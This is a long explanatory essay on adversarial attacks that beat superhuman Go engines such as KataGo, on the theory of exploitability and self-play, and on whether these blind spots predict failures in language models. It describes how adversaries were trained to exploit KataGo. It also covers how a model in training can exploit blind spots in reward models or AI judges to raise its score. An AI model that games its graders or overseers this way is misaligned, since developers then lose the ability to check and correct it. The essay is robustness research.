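# Whether blind spots in Go and chess engines predict hidden failures in other superhuman AI

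## What was found in Go and chess engines, and what it is said to predict

A game engine is a program that plays a board game such as chess or Go. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and each tries to surround territory and capture the other's stones. AlphaGo, an engine from the AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Yet in 2022 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat KataGo, an open-source engine stronger than AlphaGo and than any human professional. He won 14 of the 15 games in one series, according to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board*. He got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it whole. Pelrine said that a human opponent would have found the manoeuvre "easy to spot".

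In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained a program, the adversary, to beat one particular opponent. The adversary is otherwise a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it. Pelrine, a co-author and the team's Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its game records. He then played without a computer's help on a public Go server and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, though a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

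Shin Jin-seo, South Korea's top professional, received a head start when he played KataGo in three normal games in July 2026. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had two free stones, worth about 17 points, and five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. Shin lost the first game and won the next two, which Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) attributes to a strategy of avoiding fights and holding territory. By contrast, an amateur who knew the trick could give KataGo nine stones and still win. The comparison is imperfect because the networks are several years apart and KataGo's training has included ring positions since December 2022, but it illustrates how vulnerable to a trick a very strong engine can be.

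In a related problem, chess engines sometimes give contradictory evaluations of positions that must be worth the same. Researchers disagree about what these findings imply for other powerful AI systems, especially language models and the models that grade them.

### How the engines work

KataGo follows the method that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, used to learn chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The method combines a neural network, a search procedure that uses the network, and a way of producing training games.

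The network takes in a board position *s* and outputs a policy *p* and a value *v*, often written (p, v) = f(s). The policy gives each possible move a probability, which serves as a first guess at which moves are worth considering. The value estimates the result, from +1 for a sure win to −1 for a sure loss. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's 2022 network, playing on these outputs alone, was about as good as a top-100 European player.

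Monte Carlo tree search then looks ahead. It builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time, by walking down from the current board. At each step of the walk, the usual rule picks the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where Q is the average result of that move so far, P is the policy's probability for it, N counts how often the search has been there, and c is a constant. The Q term favours moves that have done well. The rest of the formula favours moves that the policy rates highly and the search has seldom tried. When the walk reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search adds the result to the averages of every move along the path. One such walk is a visit. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the policy keeps the tree from growing too broad and the value keeps it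 from growing too deep.

More visits mean stronger ordinary play. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits a move for KataGo's December 2023 network. But the search relies on the network's policy to choose which moves to explore and on its value estimates to judge the resulting positions. If the value is wrong for a whole class of positions, and the policy gives the refutation a low probability, extra visits mostly repeat the same mistake until the search reaches the capture itself. KataGo's lost games fit this description. Wang and colleagues found that its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, then collapsed, often a single move before the ring was captured.

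The training data come from self-play, in which the engine plays against copies of itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes a network that starts with random parameters and adds its games to a queue, from which older games drop out. Training moves the network's policy towards the moves played in those games and its value estimates towards their results. Because the engine searches before each move, it plays slightly better than the network could unaided, which gives the network a stronger player to imitate throughout training. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero overtook the champion chess engine Stockfish after four hours of training and, in Go, the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol after eight.

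The drawback of self-play is that an engine trains only on positions that arise when it plays copies of itself. *Reinforcement Learning* warns that training against one's current self can lead to overfitting. KataGo's developers had seen a mild case of this well before the ring attack. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a progress report on KataGo's training, notes that self-play makes a bot very good at ordinary games, but that modern bots all failed on one special Go problem.

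David Wu, who created KataGo, explained why it might misjudge ring-shaped groups in a comment on the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Connected stones form a group, the empty points beside a group are its liberties, and a group with no liberties left is captured. KataGo's network is convolutional, so at each layer a point on the board exchanges information only with its near neighbours. An easy way for such a network to count liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone along the group. This works when the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can keep circulating, so the same liberties are counted two or three times and a group in danger looks safe. A correct method would have to track which stones it had already counted. Wu estimated that large rings matter in fewer than one natural game in a thousand, too few for training to favour the harder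 method. He was a little over 70 per cent confident in this account. An engine with a different type of network later lost to the same kind of attack, so convolution cannot be the whole cause, but the scarcity of rings in the training data remains a possible cause.

### How a language model differs

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very wide range of human writing. Post-training then shapes how it answers. In one form, people compare answers, developers train a reward model to predict those preferences, and the reward model's scores guide further training. In another, a program grades the answers, for example by checking a mathematical result or running code. Neither form has a fixed opponent, and only the automatically graded tasks have anything like winning or losing. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer. This resembles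 search because it uses more computation on hard cases, but the models do not work through a tree of legal moves. Developers also use language models as judges to grade other models' answers. A judge or reward model is in some ways closer to KataGo's position than a chatbot is, because the model being trained gets many attempts to raise its score.

### Average case and worst case

A system's average-case performance is how well it does in the situations it normally meets, while its worst-case performance is how well it does in the situations that are worst for it, including those an opponent chooses. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Wu called strong Go engines "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who heads the non-profit research group FAR.AI and worked on the attacks, now prefers "typically superhuman". The essay Wu replied to does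 not call the engines superhuman at all, because strong human players can beat them. It is less confusing to use "superhuman" to mean better than the best humans in ordinary play, and to treat performance in rare or hostile conditions separately.

Some arithmetic shows how the two can come apart. Suppose that an engine has a blind spot, a recognisable class of positions that it systematically misjudges, and that such a position comes up in one ordinary game in a thousand. Even if the engine loses every one of those games, a complete repair would raise its win rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody would notice from its results, and training that rewards wins has little reason to fix it. An opponent who can bring the position about in nine games out of ten, however, will win nine games out of ten. The blind spot has then become an exploit, a repeatable way of gaining from the error.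 (Game theorists have a measure for this, exploitability, which is roughly how much a policy loses to the opponent best suited to beat it.)

Any process that tries many inputs and keeps whatever scores well can end up in a blind spot, even without a malicious opponent. So can a system that handles a very large number of cases.

### Three claims of different strength

People who cite the Go result use it to support at least three different claims. The weakest is that a system can be superhuman on average and still have flaws that take little effort to exploit. One good example proves this, provided that the system really is superhuman in ordinary play and that the attacker wins through a specific weakness and not by being the better player. Wang and colleagues checked the second condition by showing that amateurs can beat their adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals.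 Wu and others in the computer Go community confirmed the weakness independently. Whether the exploit took little effort is debatable, since finding it took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Once it was found, a strong amateur could use it without a computer's help.

A single example is weak evidence that most trained superhuman systems can be exploited with little effort. Better evidence would come from attacking superhuman systems built in different ways, with similar effort on each, and recording the failed attacks as well as the successful ones. The existing cases fall short of that. Players have used the ring against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai, but these engines probably all learned in much the same way, so they are not five independent cases. A DeepMind team separately found a way to beat a version of AlphaZero. *Even Superhuman Go AIs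 Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) treats the two discoveries together as strong evidence that the AlphaZero approach is intrinsically vulnerable. That is a reasonable reading, but it concerns only one approach to training, and poker and Stratego programs learn by other methods that may be more robust.

The transfer claim, that the blind spots of game engines indicate where or why other AI systems will fail, is the hardest to test. Language models have jailbreaks, prompts that draw out material their developers trained them to withhold, but this does not confirm the claim, because anyone could learn it without studying Go. The claim would gain support if researchers traced the engines' errors to a particular cause, found the same cause in language models, and predicted failures there that nobody had seen. It would lose support if the errors depended on something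 only the engines have, such as self-play against a near-identical opponent.

### The case for and against reading engines as a warning

Gleave and colleagues argue that making a system more capable does not make it robust. Image classifiers have long been vulnerable to adversarial inputs, such as pictures with a little invisible static added, and many people expected the problem to fade as systems improved. They chose KataGo to test that hope. It plays far above human level, was trained in a game where each side tries to beat the other, and looks ahead before it moves. Tseng and colleagues add that an attacker in Go has only a limited set of legal moves, and that the ring attack is simple enough for people to teach novices to defend against it. They tried three defences, and new adversaries got past all of them. Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Board*, therefore expect defence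 to be even harder in more complicated real-world settings, and Gleave sees little near-term prospect of patching jailbreaks if nobody can fix Go engines.

They also worry about AI that supervises AI. If a reward model has blind spots, a model in training can earn a higher score by exploiting them than by doing the task. One reply is that people can label the bad answers and developers can then retrain the reward model, so the problem requires more data but doesn't last. This seems right for tasks that people can judge, but it is much less reassuring when the answers are too complex for a person to check, which is where developers would most like to rely on an AI judge.

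The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus draws a broader lesson in *David beats Go-liath*. He treats KataGo's defeat, along with the errors of chatbots and driverless cars, as a sign that deep learning cannot be trusted to apply what it has learned to new circumstances. The computer scientist Huan Zhang was more guarded, telling Scientific American that he thought the most important lesson was how poorly people understand the AI systems they build.

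Skeptics accept the Go result but doubt how far it generalizes. Wang and colleagues concede that Go engines may be unusually vulnerable, and some specialists in multi-agent learning consider it well known that simple self-play leaves a policy open to exploitation. On this view, KataGo is a small network that learned a narrow game through self-play and owes a good deal of its superhuman strength to search, so a large model trained on a wide range of text might have no comparable gap. The argument from Go to harder domains works only if Go is the easier case, and only some of the differences between Go and those domains support that assumption.

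| Difference | Go or chess engine | Language model | Which it should make more fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Games between copies of one player | Broad text, then feedback or grading | Engine |
| Network size | At most a few hundred million parameters | Often thousands of times larger | Engine, if size brings robustness |
| Feedback for an attacker | A clear win or loss after every game | Success is often a matter of judgement | Engine |
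| Possible inputs | A few hundred legal moves at most | Any text at all | Language model |
| Pressure in training | An opponent who is trying to win | Mostly raters and automatic checks | Language model |
| Search | Many continuations for each move | None, or written reasoning | Language model, in the main |

The sceptics' strongest point seems to be about training data, because it offers an explanation for the failure. KataGo's games contained almost no rings, and the network misjudged them. But although a language model's training text covers many subjects, it does not cover every odd combination of them, and nobody can list the gaps in advance as one can list the shapes on a Go board. Go's narrowness gives an attacker fewer options, but it also means the engine has no knowledge from outside the game, whereas a person who has never seen a ring captured still knows what a ring is.

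Search makes KataGo harder to beat, and Wang and colleagues found that their adversary won less often as KataGo used more search visits. But search corrects the ring error much less than it improves ordinary play, which it lifts from professional to far beyond human level. It therefore widens the gap between the strength suggested by the engine's record and its play in a blind spot. A language model that reasons at length before answering could have the same problem if every step rests on the same mistaken judgement.

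## Why theory expects strong average play to allow cheap defeats

Match results record how an engine did against the opponents it happened to meet. Exploitability measures how it would do against the opponent best suited to beat it. Go and chess are zero-sum games, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses, and for two-player games of this kind the definition is

exploitability(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v

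Here π is the engine's policy, meaning its whole method of choosing moves, including search, and σ is any policy an opponent might adopt. The opponent's average payoff is u(σ, π), counting a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The best response is the policy that achieves the maximum payoff against this particular engine. The value of the game, v, is the payoff the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. The difference between the maximum payoff and v is what the opponent gains from the engine's mistakes, so a perfect engine has an exploitability of zero.

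Nobody knows the value of Go on a full-sized board, but it cancels out if each player takes Black in half the games. Exploitability is then the best response's average payoff, which can't exceed 1. Calculating a best response is infeasible because Go has around 10^172 possible positions, so researchers instead train an opponent and treat its average payoff as a lower bound. The adversary that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo won 97 per cent of its games, for an average of 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.94.

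Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that, by this measure, a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. If the strong program always answers the same way, an opponent who knows the line can repeat it in every game. For Go and chess, it is therefore more useful to ask how hard a program is to exploit. Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring how much training another program needs to find an exploit. Tseng and colleagues use three tests: whether the engine makes losing blunders that a person would avoid, how much computing power it takes to train an adversary, and whether the engine can overcome a weakness by searching longer.

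### Why a good record reveals so little

A sound player doesn't need to look for its opponent's weaknesses, so games against strong opponents may not expose them. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who picks at random breaks even on average against everyone, including a player who always picks rock. Timbers and colleagues found a similar effect in Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game used in research. A near-perfect program beat one that was slightly more exploitable than a player choosing at random, but it won only 30 per cent of what a best response could have won.

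Conversely, two programs that look equal in a match can differ greatly under attack. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) describes agents for a digital card game that were closely matched head to head but 28 points apart against programs trained to beat them. That gap comes from a single training run against each agent, so its size is uncertain.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, report that their agent for an online strategy game beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18, and topped the public rankings for ten weeks. These results are good evidence of superhuman play, but they also set no limit on how well a program trained specifically to beat the agent might do against it.

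### The arithmetic of steering

Take again the engine that loses whenever a one-in-a-thousand kind of position comes up. Let *p* be the share of games in which a particular opponent brings such a position about, and *q* the opponent's chance of winning the other games. The opponent's overall win rate is

p + (1 − p) · q

A weak player might win 1 per cent of games without the trick. The table shows how that player's results change as their ability to steer increases.

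| Share of games reaching the blind spot | Win rate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (no steering) | 1.1% | −0.98 |
| 1% | 2.0% | −0.96 |
| 10% | 10.9% | −0.78 |
| 50% | 50.5% | +0.01 |
| 90% | 90.1% | +0.80 |

A player who makes the position ten times as common as usual still loses nearly every game. To win more often than not, the player has to reach it in about half of all games, or 500 times the natural rate. So even a blind spot where the system always fails can be of little use to anyone who can't reliably reach it. But how often they need to reach it depends on what counts as success. An attacker who needs to fool a system only once, and who reaches its blind spot in 1 per cent of attempts, has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries.

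In a board game the engine makes half the moves, so an attacker can steer the game into a chosen position only if the engine plays moves that allow it. If the attacker needs three such concessions and the engine makes each with a probability of 97 per cent, the attack succeeds 91 per cent of the time. At a probability of 50 per cent, it succeeds only about 12 per cent of the time. These probabilities depend heavily on whether the engine underrates or overrates the positions the attacker needs. An engine that underrates them will avoid them, which slightly weakens its ordinary play but also makes the attack harder. If it overrates them, it will head towards them, because its search favours moves that lead to high estimates. KataGo made the second kind of error, so its estimates did not lead it to change course as the adversary surrounded its ring.

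### Why training leaves the gap open

Most training minimises an average. If rare positions make up a share *r* of the training data, the average error is

(1 − r) · (error in common positions) + r · (error in rare positions)

If *r* is 0.001, a complete repair lowers the average error by at most 0.001. Suppose the repair requires a more complicated method, which takes up some of the network's capacity and raises the error elsewhere from 0.100 to 0.102. The average error then rises, so training will settle on the flawed method. A developer who minimised the worst error instead of the average would choose the more complicated method. David Wu's account of why KataGo miscounts the liberties of a ring follows this pattern.

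Self-play should correct a weakness better than training on a fixed set of examples, but only if one copy of the engine tries the attack that exploits it. The data change with the engine, so if one copy found a way to beat the other, the winning moves would become more common, the losing copy would meet them more often, and *r* would rise until the engine learned a defence. Wang and colleagues therefore expected self-play to have removed the exploits that are easy to discover. However, both copies use the same network. If it rates a surrounded ring as safe, the defending copy has little reason to rescue the ring, and the attacking copy has little reason to surround it in the first place. Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest that an engine whose only opponent reasons exactly as it does may explore too little and get stuck.

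Results from games small enough for researchers to calculate exploitability exactly give some support for this. In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026), programs that began some of their training games from positions supplied in advance reached low exploitability in hard-to-explore games with a fixed amount of computing. In games with hidden information, however, the method can bias the strategy the program learns.

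### How self-play can go round in circles

Self-play can also fail when each new version beats the last. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) observe that the method assumes transitivity, meaning that if the new version beats the old one, it should also beat everything the old one beat. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this assumption because scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, but scissors loses to rock.

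Suppose that version 1 always plays rock. Training against it produces version 2, which always plays paper and wins every game. Version 3 beats version 2 by always playing scissors, though it would lose every game to version 1. Version 4 beats version 3 by always playing rock, which makes it identical to version 1. A developer who compared each version only with its predecessor would see the newer version win every game in all three comparisons. But every version loses all its games to some simple opponent, so exploitability stays at its maximum of 1, and training never produces the unexploitable policy, which plays each option with probability one third.

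A standard remedy is fictitious play, in which each new version responds to the whole history of earlier play, not just the latest version. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching strategy alone. Other methods train against a population of opponents.

Cycling is a less certain explanation for what happened in Go. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games where both players see everything, as they do in Go. It can fail to converge in games with hidden information, such as poker, or in games that aren't zero-sum. But the proof applies to an idealised procedure, and KataGo has a finite network that trained on a tiny fraction of possible positions. It could have kept its blind spot without cycling, because it never visited the relevant positions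 in training.

The two problems could also combine, as a commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggested. A network that can't learn to recognise rings in general might lose to rings in the top left corner until it is trained to defend there. The attacker would then switch to the top right, and the network would lose its defence of the first corner while learning to defend the second. This could continue around the four corners indefinitely, with the network improving against its current attacker each time.

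Some researchers argue that such cycles matter less as players get better. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) hypothesizes that games people enjoy have many styles that beat one another in cycles at middling levels of skill, and few at the top. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found this pattern in the records of online chess servers. If it held for all possible players, an engine as strong as KataGo should have been unlikely to lose to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

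But the records contain only the styles that people use. Balduzzi and colleagues note that a player who seems simply worse than the rest may belong to a cycle that nobody has seen in full. Someone who had only watched rock play paper would conclude that rock was the weaker strategy. KataGo's adversary likewise looked hopeless against every opponent except KataGo.

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) provides better evidence against the pessimistic view of self-play. It compared training methods over 7,000 runs in five games, calculating exploitability exactly. The specialised methods, including ones based on fictitious play, did not outperform generic ones that make successful actions more likely. Plain self-play with sensible settings may therefore deserve less blame than it usually gets. But exploitability can be calculated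 exactly only in games far smaller than Go, and results from such games are weaker evidence about positions that training never reaches.

### Perfect play exists, and exploits can be hard to find

Game theory allows a strong player to have no weaknesses. In a finite game with alternating moves, no chance and nothing hidden, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. One can prove this by labelling every final position with its result, then working backwards to the start, labelling each earlier position with the best result that the player to move can reach. An engine that followed these labels would be unexploitable. Poker has unexploitable strategies too, although they involve choosing some actions at random.

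Tree search would also find the right move eventually. *On Monte-Carlo tree search for deterministic games* (2017) cites a proof by Kocsis and Szepesvári that the standard version of the method converges on the right answer. However, *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) refers to worst cases in which the time needed grows exponentially or faster. If a refutation lies 20 moves ahead and each position offers ten reasonable moves, an exhaustive search has to examine 10^20 lines of play. Good pruning greatly reduces that number, but it relies on the same network estimates that are wrong in a blind spot.

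The attacker also has to find a way to win. Timbers and colleagues trained a program to beat their own AlphaZero-style chess agent. It beat a version saved early in training but failed against later ones. The later versions were far from perfect, since the finished agent could not beat the stronger settings of the chess engine Stockfish. The attacking program apparently never won a game against them, so it had no wins to learn from.

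*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme example, using cryptography to construct a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) whose errors exist but are infeasible to find. Each input carries a digital signature, and the classifier rejects any input whose signature doesn't match. An attacker who alters an input to cause a mistake must also forge a new signature, which would take an impractical amount of computation if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The construction is artificial, and it is not known whether anything similar could protect an image classifier. Computational hardness can also make defense more difficult. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) proves that for some tasks a robust classifier exists and the data are sufficient to identify it, but learning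 it takes an infeasible amount of computation.

We therefore need evidence about how much searching it takes to find a winning strategy before concluding that an engine that makes mistakes is easy to beat, and general theory doesn't provide it.

### What plays the opponent for a language model

A language model has no opponent in the way a Go engine does, but several things can make its rare failures more common. The closest match to an opponent is a hostile user. A Go player controls only half the moves and depends on the engine's replies to reach a position it misplays, whereas a user writes the whole prompt. Steering the model therefore takes almost no effort, and most of the effort goes into finding a prompt that works. However, Wang and colleagues attacked a fixed engine that they could query without limit, while a company can update its model, limit queries or close accounts.

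A training process can play the same part without hostile intent. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, considers arrangements in which a "helper" model trains or checks a main model. It rates the danger by the main model's incentive and ability to exploit the helper. The incentive is high when training maximises the helper's score, as with a reward model, and low when the main model merely learns to imitate examples. It is in between when the helper only audits the finished model, because developers may still use the audit results to decide which training runs to keep. These ratings are judgements, not measurements.

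According to the essay, the adversary in such a case may simply be the routine that adjusts a network's weights in small steps. Unlike a Go opponent, this routine adjusts the model toward a higher score. It will lead the model into the helper's blind spot only if doing so scores better than doing the task well, and if the model's early attempts come close enough to the blind spot for the score to reward them. Some training methods also learn directly from people's comparisons, so they have no separate reward model to exploit.

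The mix of inputs can also change without an opponent. If a class of requests that a model handles badly grows from 0.1 to 5 per cent of its traffic, the model's overall failure rate rises to about 5 per cent. That could be serious, but it is far below the 90 per cent that a skilled opponent might achieve, because nobody is deliberately selecting requests that make the model fail.

Finally, rare failures turn up through volume alone. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the chance of at least one failure in *n* queries as

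1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where each *p* is the probability that one query produces the unwanted behaviour. If every query carries a one-in-a-million risk, a test of a thousand queries has a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the problem, while a million real queries have a 63 per cent chance of triggering it. Volume makes a failure likely to happen somewhere without making it any more frequent, whereas steering raises the frequency itself.

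Jones and colleagues also found that the risk from the most dangerous queries grows predictably as the number of queries increases. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their estimates of misuse risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 86 per cent of the time. The method helps predict what many similar users will run into, but it assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, which is not true when an attacker learns from each failure.

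### What carries over from zero-sum games

The steering calculation applies to all these cases because it needs only a system with good average results, a rare class of inputs that the system gets wrong, and something that makes those inputs more common. The argument about training pressure also applies wherever developers minimise an average.

Exploitability is harder to define outside zero-sum games. In a zero-sum game, the opponent's best response is also the most harmful one. In other games the two can differ, since a user may gain from a model's error without hurting anyone, and the most damaging prompt may benefit nobody. There may also be no single value of the game to subtract when calculating exploitability, because different equilibria can give a player different payoffs. Fictitious play is no longer guaranteed to reach equilibrium either. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning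 in games* (2026) recounts how Lloyd Shapley proved in 1964 that it fails to do so in some games, using a game with only three options for each player.

Outside games, making a system more robust may also worsen its average performance. A perfect Go engine would be no weaker against ordinary opponents, so in Go there is no basic conflict between average and worst-case play. Image classifiers do seem to face such a conflict. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a leading 2022 classifier hardened against attack scored 84 per cent on unaltered pictures, a level ordinary classifiers had reached four years earlier. In this respect Go is the easier case, as people who treat it as a warning argue.

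Theory alone shows that a system can be superhuman on average and still be easy to exploit. For example, someone could modify a perfect engine to resign whenever a particular odd pattern of stones appears in a corner. If the pattern almost never arises by accident but an opponent can easily place it, the engine will have a superb record but lose to any opponent who knows the pattern.

Theory provides only half the support needed for the prevalence claim, that most trained superhuman systems have exploits that take little effort to find. Perfect play is out of reach in a game as large as Go, so any practical engine will make mistakes, but the theory doesn't establish how much effort it takes to find them. The FAR.AI essay's guess that a moderately resourced attacker could exploit every current system that does anything difficult is based mainly on attackers' long record of breaking defences.

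Theory gives the transfer claim the least support. It gives good reason to look for failures in both engines and language models where training data are scarce and where something selects for failure, but that leaves an enormous number of places to look. Nobody derived the ring attack from the definition of exploitability, and the definition is no more useful for predicting which prompts a language model will mishandle.

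## Attack experiments on superhuman Go engines

To find out how much effort an exploit takes, researchers freeze a trained system and train a second program only to beat it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, tried this on simulated humanoid robots that had learned simple sports through self-play. In one contest, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47 per cent of the time, while one trained only to beat this runner won 86 per cent, after less than 3 per cent as many training steps as the runner had taken. It never stood up but fell to the ground in a contorted position, which led the runner to make bad moves.

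To check that the runner's observations were at fault, the researchers hid the adversary's position from it. The runner then won 99 per cent of its races, although it did worse against an ordinary blocker when that blocker's position was hidden. A limp opponent and one that moved at random each won less than 1 per cent of the time, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner. The attack worked less well in sumo wrestling, where anyone who falls over loses at once, and the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents against two of the three wrestlers. None of these robots was superhuman, so stronger players might not have had this weakness.

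### Training an adversary against KataGo

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Their adversary could give KataGo's network any position and read its outputs, but had no access to its weights. Anyone who downloads the engine can do at least this much. During a game the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player, and KataGo did not learn from its defeats.

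Like KataGo, the adversary combined a network with tree search, but it played its training games against KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. During search, it used KataGo's network to predict each reply, whereas an engine in self-play can model its opponent as choosing moves the same way it does. These predictions were accurate when KataGo played without search, but they underestimated KataGo's strength when it used search.

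The adversary started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against the finished engine, so the team gave it a curriculum of progressively stronger opponents. The first was an early, weak version of KataGo playing without search, and whenever the adversary won more than half its games, it moved on to a later version. Once it could beat the most recent network, the team raised KataGo's search in steps to 131,072 visits a move, requiring a 75 per cent win rate before each increase. This curriculum was possible because KataGo's developers had published versions from throughout its training. Someone attacking a commercial system would probably not have access to earlier versions.

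Training KataGo took the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on a V100, a chip widely used in AI research. Training the finished adversary took 2,223 days, or 14 per cent of that, but a version saved after using 7.6 per cent of KataGo's training compute won 94 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary played only about 1 million training games, compared with KataGo's 57 million, but each game took more compute late in the curriculum because KataGo was searching so much. The attack was too costly for most hobbyists, but a company could easily afford it.

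### The passing exploit

A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. The team's first adversary secured one corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board, placed a few stones in KataGo's territory and passed. KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent, so it passed too. But under the scoring rules in use, an empty area that touches stones of both colours belongs to neither player. The adversary's scattered stones therefore cancelled most of KataGo's territory, and the adversary won with its corner. On average, KataGo predicted a win by 134 points just before its final pass, but lost by 86.

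KataGo only had to keep playing and capture the stray stones, as a novice would. *Human games* includes two games in which Tony Wang, a co-author and a novice at Go, beat this adversary by 253.5 and 314.5 points. The adversary still won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, although it was trained with only 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo.

Some Go players doubted that this was a real exploit, because two people finishing such a game would agree that the stray stones were dead and award the win to KataGo. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these computer rules more often than under any other set, and that its network receives the rules as an input. They had also switched off the settings that make KataGo pass more readily against people. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level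 Go AIs* made the same point about the settings, but added that the computer rules are still not the ones people normally use.

The reply shows that KataGo made a genuine error in the game it had trained to play. However, the passing exploit is poor evidence about superhuman systems. Without search, KataGo plays at a professional level, and the team estimated that this network needed about 128 visits a move to surpass the best humans. The adversary's win rate fell to 15 per cent at 8 visits. When the adversary simulated KataGo's search in full, it won 88 per cent of games at 8 visits but only 8 per cent at 16.

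### The encirclement exploit

The team then barred KataGo from passing until nothing could change the result. *Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, says the team did this to keep new adversaries from getting stuck on the same trick. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched engine, which was about as strong as before in ordinary play. A new adversary, trained the same way against the patched engine, learned to surround and capture rings of stones.

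In *Game analysis*, Pelrine describes a typical game. The adversary plays poor moves from the start, and by move 9 KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is above 90 per cent. At move 20 the adversary starts a small group that already looks lost in one quarter of the board. KataGo's stones close around this group and join up into a ring. From move 74 the adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside, over more than a hundred moves. Until move 189 KataGo can still save the ring with a simple move and win by a huge margin, but it plays elsewhere.

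Wang and colleagues suggest that someone who had played for only a few months might have found the saving move. Capture is one of the first things a Go player learns, and a person counts a group's liberties the same way whether or not it forms a ring. The adversary played more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, a novice grade.

Against KataGo, the same adversary had the following results. It used 600 visits a move throughout.

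| KataGo's visits a move | KataGo's ordinary strength | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | Professional | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | Superhuman | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | Far beyond human | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | Far beyond human | 72% | 50 |

These games were against KataGo without the patch, which had created a new weakness. In some Go standoffs, whoever moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass, but the patch prevented KataGo from passing. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs, but it lost to the original KataGo. The encirclement adversary beat both versions, so its success did not depend on the patch.

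The last two figures are less precise than the others. With 50 games, the true win rate at 10 million visits could be from about 58 to 84 per cent, and chance could explain the whole difference between 82 and 72 per cent. KataGo also split its search across 1,024 parallel threads at that setting, which makes it somewhat weaker for the same number of visits. Even so, 10 million visits would take more than an hour a move on a good home computer. The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, each from the last point at which it could still have won. Given a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five positions.

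The evidence that KataGo was superhuman is indirect. The team compared this network with older engines rather than playing it against top professionals. One of those engines, ELF OpenGo, had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. The resulting estimate has a wide margin of error, but it puts KataGo at 512 visits more than 600 rating points above the best human. The 97.3 per cent result came at eight times as many visits.

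An attacker could not have found the encirclement exploit just by playing oddly. The team scripted several crude attacks, such as playing at random around the edge of the board or mirroring KataGo's moves. The edge attack won 45 per cent of games when KataGo played Black without search, but none of the scripts did well once KataGo had four visits of search. Although professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, the team knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before. Years of heavy use by skilled people are therefore weak evidence that a system has no serious exploit.

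### Transfer to other engines

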